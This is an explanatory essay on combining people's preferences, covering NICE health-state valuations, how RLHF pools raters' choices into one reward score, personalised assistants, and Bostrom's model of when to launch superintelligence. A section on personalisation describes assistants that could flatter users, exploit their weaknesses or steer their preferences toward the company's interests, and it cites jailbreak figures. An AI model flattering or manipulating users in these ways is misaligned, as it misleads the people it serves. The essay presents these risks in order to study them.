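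People differ greatly in how they compare the worst health state with death. Of 874 people who completed the survey in Britain, 39% preferred that state to death. Values for it ranged from 1 down to −9.42, with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The most extreme values may partly reflect confusion, and a few of them can noticeably lower a mean.

The tool, which took about nine minutes on average, still produced values that correctly predicted 78% of people's choices between pairs of states that the researchers had set aside as a test. Guessing would give 50%. Even when a person's values for two states were nearly equal, the predictions were right 68% of the time.

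As in the Dutch pension plans, personal characteristics were a poor guide to preferences. Age, sex, education, income, religion, children and experience of illness together explained only about 8% of the differences between people's values. Older people tended to give poor health a higher value, but age alone explained 2.6%. Separate value sets for different groups would therefore still be wrong for most group members. The sample was younger and better educated than the population, so these percentages might differ in a representative sample.

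### The case for common values

With such a tool, the NHS could in principle value each patient's treatment by that patient's own answers. Suppose the two people in the example both have extreme pain, and a medicine would restore them to full health for £12,000 a year. By their own values, the medicine costs £30,000 per QALY for the first and £84,000 for the second. The NHS would treat the first and leave the second in pain because that person values life more highly. A common value set gives both the same claim to treatment. It also removes the reason patients would have to exaggerate their suffering if their own answers decided what they received.

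NICE also needs a common scale to compare conditions. If migraine patients' values determined the benefit of migraine drugs and cancer patients' values determined the benefit of cancer drugs, one drug might look like better value only because different people had judged the benefits.

The shared budget is another reason for using common values. Whether to take a medicine is a divisible decision, but whether the NHS should pay for it is much closer to an indivisible one. NICE makes a single recommendation for a group of patients, and free choice under a fixed budget can lower total health, as in the heart treatment example. Common values therefore suit funding decisions, but they are a poor guide to which funded treatment a particular patient should choose. A doctor can use that patient's own values instead.

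The common values need not be averages or cover the whole United Kingdom. Schneider notes that NICE uses a British value set to make recommendations for England, and that local authorities could have their own value sets. Collecting local values is worth the expense only if they would change enough decisions.

### Patients or the public

NICE takes its health values from a representative sample of the public. The public pays for the NHS and anyone may need it, whereas patients with a particular condition have a stake in how highly NICE values their treatment. The main argument for asking patients is that they know what the condition is like, while healthy people have to imagine it and may get it wrong.

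Asking patients for their own health values is becoming practical. *Using the online elicitation of personal utility functions approach* (Schneider, Blankart and Brazier, 2024) describes a value set built from the answers of just 122 Germans with rheumatic diseases.

Patients might not benefit from having their own values count. People often adapt to a long illness and rate it less bad than outsiders do. Using those higher values would make treatments that relieve the illness look less worthwhile and treatments that prolong life look more worthwhile, as in the table for extreme pain. In the British survey, people with experience of severe illness did not give significantly different values from the rest, but only 49 of the 874 were living with severe problems at the time, too few to settle the question.

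Researchers also influence whose values count when they discard answers. The 1993 survey left out 399 people, or 12%, because of missing answers. Schneider finds this worrying because those people probably differed from the others. Schneider also opposes automatically removing answers that merely look irrational. Rowen and colleagues dropped answers that participants said they would reconsider, which is easier to justify but may give more weight to people who feel sure of themselves.

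People also disagree about what to ask the public. The time trade-off asks people to imagine their own lives, but NICE uses the answers to set priorities for everyone. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that such decisions should rest on public deliberation instead of private preferences. The two approaches can lead to opposite priorities. According to OHE, many respondents asked how the NHS should treat people at the end of life put better quality of life ahead of longer life. The new value set, however, tends to favour medicines that prolong life.

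NICE can take such judgements into account outside the value set. It already multiplies the QALYs gained by people with the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, on the grounds that the public wants to give these patients priority. OHE's research suggests that these weights don't match public preferences well and need adjusting.

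## AI assistants trained on pooled ratings

The NHS needs common values because it buys everyone's medicines from one budget. A company that runs an AI assistant has more freedom, since it can give one user a short answer and another a long one at little extra cost. But the usual training method pools many people's ratings into one score, and every user gets an assistant trained to maximise that score.

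### From ratings to a single score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out its steps in a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*:

1. A language model writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People called raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
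4. The developer trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The reward model normally uses the logistic function σ, as choice experiments do:

Share of raters who prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

If 60% of raters pick A, its score must be 0.41 higher than B's, because σ(0.41) = 0.60. This makes sense if all raters want the same thing and sometimes pick the wrong answer by accident. The formula therefore treats the 40% who picked B as mistaken, even if they firmly prefer it.

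The last step of training can magnify a small lead in the ratings. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. With a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained assistant might also give A 60% of the time. With a penalty one tenth as strong, it would give A 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe an extreme form of this as preference collapse, in which the assistant keeps returning to a few favoured answers.

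### When strength of preference counts

Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If each rater picks the answer they value more, A wins by 60 to 40. But B has the higher average utility, 0.94 against 0.60, because the majority would lose only 0.1 by getting B, while the minority loses 1 by getting A. One error-free choice per rater doesn't show how large these losses are.

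Errors can reveal it. People are more likely to pick the wrong answer when the two are nearly as good for them. Suppose each rater picks A with probability σ(k × gap), where the gap is that person's utility from A minus their utility from B, and a higher k means fewer errors. With a k of 1, majority raters pick A 52% of the time and minority raters 27%, so A gets only 42% of the choices and B wins. The result changes again as raters become more consistent:

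| Consistency (k) | Majority raters who pick A | Minority raters who pick A | Total share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 60% |

A wins once k exceeds about 16. A developer could therefore change the winner from B to A by training raters to be more careful, without changing anyone's preferences.

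The type of error also matters. If every rater clicked the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the question, A would get 58%. Those errors can't be used to measure how much people care, because their rate doesn't depend on it.

### Pooled ratings as a Borda count

With more than two answers, the reward model amounts to a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the model ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the share of comparisons an answer wins against a randomly chosen alternative. They assume unlimited ratings, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

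When the scores fit the ratings as well as possible, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so answers with higher scores must have higher actual win rates.

Under a Borda count, an answer's score depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose raters make no errors, and the developer adds a third answer, C, which everyone considers slightly worse than B. The 60% now rank the answers A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its win rate is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other head to head.

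Here the extra answer happens to help the answer with the higher average utility, but extra versions of A would help A. As Halpern and colleagues point out, language models often produce many near copies of the same answer. The scores can therefore depend on how many versions of each answer the raters saw. One proposed correction gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, though someone still has to define close resemblance.

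Borda counts favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. An example in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concerns three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Users who want long | Users who want short | Users who slightly prefer medium | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
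| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |

If raters make no errors and choose at random when indifferent, the medium summary wins 67% of its comparisons and the others win 42% each. With a k of 1, the medium summary still leads, with 50.3% against 49.8% for each of the others. Switching everyone from medium to long summaries would raise average utility by 0.33. Giving each user their favourite would raise it to 3, and this further gain of 1.67 is the value of individualising.

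The same study estimated, for 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys, that changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. The options were survey answers, not replies from an assistant, so the percentages may not apply to assistants.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, broadly, pooled ratings rank answers by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. This fails when a few people care far more than others about a particular answer. In their example, a college admissions assistant learns to say less about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students, because most of its raters are richer and find the information slightly annoying.

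Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under a Borda count. A rater who wants answer A to win might vote against a popular rival even when they prefer it to the answer it is paired with.

Real training departs from the theorem in other ways. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers reduce several raters' choices on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the scores. A 51% majority then counts as much as a 99% one, and answers are instead ranked by how many majority contests they win. The reward model also has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it can't set each answer's score separately. In simplified models of this restriction, the reward model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

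### How much users can lose

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower limit on what a group loses when an assistant learns from one pooled score instead of that group's own:

Loss ≥ c × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the ratings, ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than other groups', and c depends on the reward model and on how close training keeps the assistant to its original version. The result assumes unlimited ratings, logistic errors, scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, and a positive ε. If a group's share falls from a half to a tenth, its minimum loss rises by 80%. Under the theorem, some loss is unavoidable, but the minimum could be too small to notice.

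An experiment suggests that it can be substantial. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences, trained one reward model on the pooled ratings, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
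| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Once the majority was twice as large as the minority, the model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. But the instructions to GPT-4 built in the disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show how often real groups differ this much.

A minority can lose even when a policy is best on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked whether pooled training at least achieves high average utility. They measure this by distortion, which is the highest average utility any single policy could achieve divided by the trained assistant's average utility. In the first example with error-free raters, an assistant that gives A has a distortion of 0.94/0.60, or 1.57.

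Their main results assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone's errors follow the logistic formula with the same k, and that the number of raters is unlimited. If each rater compares only one pair, then for every method there is some population for which distortion is at least:

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

The next table shows what this means for the best possible method:

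| Consistency (k) | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible worst-case distortion | Guaranteed share of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent, because their errors are the only sign of how much they care.

Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. When k is large, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high, even without the penalty for drifting from the original model. With that penalty, it can grow exponentially with k, and it can have no limit if the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently. These figures describe the populations for which each method performs worst, and ordinary users may lose much less.

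### Disagreement between real raters

Estimating the typical loss requires ratings from many kinds of people, but developers usually collect them from a group less varied than their users. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) notes that raters are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, and cites several studies of the consequences.

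Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions language models express correlate more closely, by up to 0.3 points, with those of liberal, educated and Western people than with those of other groups. Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with opinions from many countries and found that the answers consistently matched opinions from the Global South less well. Other researchers found that models predict minority raters' choices badly even when they predict the majority's well. Halpern and colleagues also cite PRISM, a dataset of individual feedback on language models from people of different cultures, as evidence that people from different backgrounds have different views of correct behaviour.

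These studies make it hard to treat all disagreement as error. But a gap between countries' average opinions doesn't show how much anyone would gain from a different assistant. People in two countries may disagree about politics and still want the same help with a spreadsheet. Most datasets also lack repeated answers from the same people, which are needed to tell lasting preferences from wavering.

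Nationality may be a weak guide to what an individual wants, as age and income were for Dutch pension savers. If so, a separate assistant for each country could replace one average that fits individuals poorly with many such averages. A more useful dataset would record who gave each rating and let people say how much better one answer was than another. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the time people take to choose could also indicate how strongly they feel.

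### One assistant with a fairer rule

A developer that wants to keep a single assistant can change how it combines the ratings. Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. If one answer wins a majority against every other answer, the assistant always gives that one. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the assistant gives each answer a third of the time. Nash learning is less sensitive than RLHF to which answers the raters compared, but it can't recover information that the raters never gave. In the first example with error-free raters, Nash learning still chooses A.

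Chakraborty and colleagues propose a method that protects the worst-off group. It sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains one assistant to raise the lowest group's score. In the first example, such an assistant would give B about 91% of the time, and each group would have an average utility of 0.91.

In one test with GPT-4 as both rater and judge, this assistant beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. An assistant trained on a single pooled score won 55% and 45% when the first group had ten times as many raters, and 56% and 52% when the groups had equal numbers. Balancing the number of raters therefore achieved part of the improvement.

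Protecting the worst-off group also requires judging who is worst off, but people's choices don't reveal a common zero point for comparing utilities across groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities avoids this problem, and it favours the equal-weighted average. Even that average relies on everyone making errors at the same rate.

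Ratings from panels can identify this average, though anonymous ratings can't. Suppose each panel has three people from the majority and two from the minority in the first example, and each person chooses independently with a k of 1. If the developer keeps only the unanimous panels, 15.4% of them choose A. The odds depend on the sum of the five people's utility gaps, which is −1.7. Dividing that sum by five gives the correct average gap of −0.34.

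The drawback is that only 7% of panels are unanimous. The study proves that when there are more than three equally common types of user and errors are logistic, a method that trains the assistant directly on such ratings can reliably find the best policy only if it discards every disagreement. A developer can use all the data by fitting a reward model to each type of user and then averaging the models.

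One test simulated three types of users who preferred responses of different lengths. The researchers collected choices on each pair of responses until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. Training on these unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average preference from 89.6% to 93.9%. For assistants trained directly on the ratings, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

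Siththaranjan and colleagues instead keep a range of possible scores for each answer, so that disagreement stays visible. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score in 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety rules. Using a score near the bottom of each answer's range cut this to 13%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only 2 percentage points. Using low-end scores suits safety because one harmful answer can do a lot of damage, but it would favour bland answers in matters of taste.

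### Assistants for groups

Changing the rule for combining ratings can't give long summaries to the people who want them and short ones to everyone else. Many assistants already store users' instructions, settings and memories of past conversations, which a developer could use to give different people different answers.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for groups that the developer names in advance. A user can belong to several groups, such as nurses and French speakers. Training a separate model for every combination of ten groups would require up to 1,024 models and leave little data for each. The method instead trains one model that takes a user's groups into account, and it needs only one comparison per person.

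With enough ratings, every group gets the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. Small groups need a larger total sample because fewer of their members appear in it. The guarantee compares the assistant with the best single policy for that group, so it is no stronger if group membership doesn't predict what people want. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that training allows, the distortion approaches 1.

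The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of the enjoyment its own best policy would have given it, instead of 78%. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all possible replies to a question.

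Even when the groups are known, training can favour people who are easy to please. A score of 0.4 is good for a group whose answers average 0.3 but poor for one whose answers average 0.8. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026) therefore compare each answer's score with past scores for the same group. This raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8% on a test where a model had to pick which of four films a user watched next. The gain is modest, and the test doesn't show which films users would be glad to have watched.

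### Assistants for individuals

A separate reward model for each person would need far more ratings than most people will give. Most personalization methods therefore learn a set of features, such as detail and formality, from everyone's ratings and estimate only how much weight each user puts on them.

This works only if users' preferences differ in ways that let us separate the features they care about. If everyone who wants more detail also wants more formality, in the same proportion, we can't tell from the ratings which of the two they care about. Kang (2026) proves in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that efficient learning is possible if and only if the weights users give to features vary enough to reveal every feature that could change someone's best answer. The proof assumes a fixed set of known users, each with a favourite answer that is better than the next by some minimum amount.

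Although varied preferences make a single assistant worse, they make personal assistants easier to train. When the condition holds, a simple method that always acts on its current estimates has a limited total loss, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the total loss of every method in a broad class grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. With a fixed dataset and enough diversity, each halving of the expected loss requires only a constant number of extra ratings.

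The simulations that support the theory used ten users and 400,000 rounds. Learning levelled off within the first 200,000 rounds, but that is still 20,000 choices per user. Evidence from more realistic tests is mixed. Gârbacea reports gains of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a set of personalised writing and prediction tasks, while Kang cites work in which ordinary models often matched or outperformed personalised ones.

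Asking a new user a few questions can reduce the data needed. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) use anonymous ratings to find the main ways preferences vary, then estimate a new user's weights from that person's answers. They tested this on simulated tasks such as driving and moving a robot arm. It is not yet known whether it works as well for conversation.

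Gârbacea argues that personalising an assistant takes a manageable amount of computing, because a developer can store each user's preferences in a small add-on to a shared model and run thousands of add-ons on one processor. Gârbacea also claims that personalising helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. That is true only if the system identifies everyone's preferences correctly, so when it can't do so reliably, it should ask the user or keep the common default.

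### What should stay the same for everyone

Some people give high ratings to answers that do them no good. An assistant trained on one person's ratings may flatter a user who rates praise highly, or give a user who dislikes contradiction only arguments they already accept. Training on pooled ratings can also produce flattery, but a personal model can learn which kind works on a particular user. It could also exploit that user's weaknesses, or gradually steer their preferences towards whatever suits the company.

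Gârbacea's answer is to personalise within limits, in three categories:

| Behaviour | Examples | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly affects the user | tone, length, format, level of expertise | follow the user's preferences |
| Could reinforce harm | sensitive or value-laden topics, vulnerable or distressed users | personalise only with safeguards and user control |
| Affects others, or concerns facts and safety | accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties | keep the same for everyone |

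Holding answers to the same standard of accuracy for every user rules out the worst flattery, because an assistant could soften its criticism of a business plan but couldn't call a bad plan good. It works less well against selective emphasis, since an assistant can mislead someone using only true statements. Users should therefore be able to see, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them. These controls also matter for privacy, because preferences about style and subject can reveal a person's politics or health.

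Isolation is harder to prevent with a rule about accuracy. If each person's assistant presents the world from that person's point of view, people may lose the common ground they need to argue productively. Gârbacea suggests requiring assistants to include a range of views, and notes that many users would choose not to live in a bubble. If everyone consults the same assistant, society could instead lose useful disagreement. In one study Gârbacea cites, extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question, though some of those writers may have learned to see both sides.

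The case for uniform rules is strongest when an answer could hurt someone else. A user who wants help harassing a colleague may rate that help highly, but the colleague doesn't get to rate it. Developers who accept this reasoning apply the same rules against helping people harm others to all users, even those who object.

Someone still has to set the limits, and people disagree about those too. Some developers write principles for the assistant to follow instead of relying only on ratings, but Halpern and colleagues point out that choosing the principles is itself a way of combining people's preferences. Gârbacea recommends open deliberation and a way to contest the result, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. Personalisation would leave fewer questions to settle this way, because people would not need to agree on matters such as the length of a summary.

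## When to build superintelligence: one date for everyone

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure most diseases, but it might also kill everyone. Any decision about when to build it applies to everyone, because people who dislike the risk can't opt out or move away. A developer can't choose a different date for each person, as it can with the length of a summary.

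In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what launch date would be best for people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery could kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will. A more skilful surgeon may become available later.

### A gamble on a longer life

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If P is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

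(1 − P) × life expectancy after success > life expectancy without superintelligence

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, so launching raises life expectancy if P, the chance that the launch kills everyone, is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

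This choice has the same form as doctors' standard gamble, except that everyone has to take the gamble together. The model also treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it this way, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He therefore adds risk aversion, applying the formula from the pension surveys to years of life instead of money. He takes low, medium and high coefficients (γ) of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35 from studies in health economics.

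The next table shows the break-even risk for different people. The 97% is Bostrom's, and the others are illustrations that use his figure of 1,400 years.

| How the value of life grows with its length | 8 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (γ = 0) | over 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Bostrom's medium risk aversion (γ = 0.26) | 98% | 93% | 90% |
| With the square root of length (γ = 0.5) | 92% | 83% | 79% |
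| Much more slowly (γ = 0.9) | 40% | 30% | 27% |

In this model, the best date for a person depends far more on their attitude to risk than on their age. If their coefficient of risk aversion (γ) is 1 or more, no risk of immediate death is worth taking, however many years of life they might gain. Most of the pension surveys found average coefficients well above 1, but people may feel differently about risking years of life than about risking money.

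### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, because safety work may reduce the risk. In Bostrom's next model, waiting makes a launch safer, but people die of other causes in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate today (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. If it cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. The formula gives these waits in years:

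| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | launch now | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 4.8 |

The wait is longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow. Very fast progress soon makes a launch safe enough, and very slow progress makes waiting pointless when the risk is moderate.

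Other assumptions shift the date by a few years. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the paper's formulas give:

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9 years |
| People care 3% less about each later year | 11 years |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | 7 years |
| The same, but life after success is ten times as good | 4 years |
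| Twice as good, with medium risk aversion | 8 years |

Discounting the future delays the launch if success only lengthens life, because most of the extra years are far away. If life also becomes much better, impatient people want that improvement sooner, so discounting brings the launch forward. But even an infinitely good future would justify waiting more than three years in this example, because people would still want to improve their chance of reaching it.

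Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it directly. In that version of the model, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If developers can also test the system, the best plan is to base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance. They would launch early if the system kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing.

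### Whose best date?

These calculations treat everyone as having 40 years left. Suppose instead that three people have 8, 40 and 60 years left, and that the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The first should want to launch now, the second in 9 years and the third in 13. They agree about the facts and value their own lives in the same way, but the first will probably die before the date either of the others prefers.

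Bostrom accepts that people's interests in the launch date can conflict. He argues that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worse off would therefore bring the launch forward. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, which might otherwise favour waiting.

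The effect of giving extra weight to the worse off depends on who counts as worse off. If it is people with few years left, who are mostly old, the extra weight favours an early launch. If it is people who haven't yet lived many years, priority goes to the young, who have more time to wait. On a related view, life beyond about 70 adds little value. This favours a much later launch, since success would be worth less and the young would have more to lose from failure.

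Bostrom rejects this last view, partly because old age would no longer bring illness and decline. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

People's preferred dates also depend on their concern for others. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandson may want to hurry for her sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That may be true within families, but it leaves out concern for people who haven't been born.

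### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes this omission central to his criticism. He objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to future generations. He also objects that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of their other preferences. Someone may, for example, want humanity to continue even if they gain nothing from it.

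Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse this narrow perspective as the whole truth, but that working out its implications is still useful because it may be part of a sound view. The paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers might take literally.

Even limited concern for future people changes the result a good deal. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and people with 40 years left would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. They could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

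Some readers also objected that, in Bostrom's model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, provided the survivors live equally long in both cases. Most people would be appalled by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet the gamble seems worse in one respect, because it would probably end humanity.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, and that a lottery would produce very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance. People who care about equality might therefore prefer the shared gamble, while those who care about humanity's survival have reason to prefer the lottery. Life expectancy doesn't capture either concern. The readers' comparison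 also applies to the later models, which can support a launch while the risk is still substantial.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He asks for informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which he considers excessive. He guesses that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in return for a chance to live to 1,000.

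### What surveys have asked

That guess is hard to check, because surveys usually cover people's views on how likely extinction is or how fast AI should develop, not what risk they would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Kestin and Soares asked what probability people put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded.

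Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to 60–80% afterwards. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, so its answers don't represent the public.

These differences in belief matter more than most differences in age. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with 40 years left should launch now if they think the initial risk is 5%, wait 9.4 years if they think it is 50%, and wait 12.6 years if they think it is 70%. An event lasting about an hour could therefore move a person's best date by about three years without changing what they want.

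Survey answers about the pace of AI development reflect both beliefs and preferences. In February 2026, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated," and 47% said they should slow down. In a separate question, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

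In September 2026, Public First polled Americans for Politico about a different trade-off from the one in Bostrom's model. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report from Russian state media, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI to make systems safer, while 37% would accept risk to keep its lead. On a pause, 48% were in favor because existing systems are advanced enough, and 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. The timing may have affected the answers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic the week before, when a researcher's resignation post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives drew more than 110 million views.

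The most relevant survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), described superhuman AI to 2,000 American adults before asking about its benefits and risks. Of these adults, 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build it, and 66% considered possible extinction a good reason not to. Some 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. Most of the other opponents presumably wanted proof that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% supported continued development.

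Opponents were older than average and supporters younger, although Bostrom's model implies that older people have more to gain from an early launch. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a similar pattern among registered voters, with those over 65 more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI is moving too quickly. Bostrom anticipates such gaps. Old people may think AI is riskier, care about their grandchildren or doubt that they would enjoy a much longer life. They may also misjudge their own interests. The polls can't show which explanation is right, so a government shouldn't infer from the model that old people want an early launch.

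A better survey would give everyone the same facts and vary the risk. The web page *should we build asi* comes close, with an imaginary global vote on a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of extinction, but it isn't a representative survey. Researchers could start at a 0.1% risk and raise it until each person refused. They could also ask about the same gamble twice, once for the person alone and once for all of humanity. If people accepted a 10% risk for themselves but only 1% for everyone, the difference would show how much they care about things that individual life expectancy leaves out. All these polls also covered only Americans, but the consent Häggström wants would have to come from the whole world.

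### Averages, majorities and vetoes

Even perfect answers would leave the problem of choosing one date. The next table shows the remaining life expectancy of the three people in the earlier example, in years, if the launch happens at different times:

| Years left without superintelligence | Now | In 5 years | In 9 years | In 13 years | In 37 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 700 | 532 | 372 | 247 | 22 |
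| 40 | 700 | 875 | 909 | 894 | 574 |
| 60 | 700 | 913 | 980 | 996 | 776 |
| Average | 700 | 773 | 754 | 712 | 457 |

If each of the three people could have their own best date, they would average 868 years. The best single date, 5 years from now, gives an average of 773 years. Individual dates would therefore add an average of 95 years per person, but no survey can achieve that gain because all three must share a date.

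Averaging accounts for how much each person gains or loses, but someone has to decide how much weight each person gets. Giving double weight to the person with 8 years left, for example, would move the best date from 5 years to 3. The average also counts only years of life, so it leaves out the other preferences that Häggström wants to include.

A majority would choose to wait 9 years, because that is the middle person's favourite date and would win a vote against any other. But compared with a launch in 5 years, two people gain only 34 and 67 years, while the person with 8 years left to live loses 160.

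A stricter rule would allow a launch only when enough people thought that further waiting would make them worse off. In the example, one person in three thinks so now, two in three will after 9 years, and everyone will after 13. If people differ only in age, even giving everyone a veto does fairly little harm, since waiting 13 years instead of 9 lowers the average from 754 to 712.

A veto harms the others much more if the person holding it refuses the risk on principle. If a fourth person blocks any launch with a risk above 1%, the others must wait 37 years, and the person with 8 years left to live has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the fourth person refuses any risk at all, the launch never happens, because the risk in the model never reaches zero. The other three could then expect to live an average of 36 more years.

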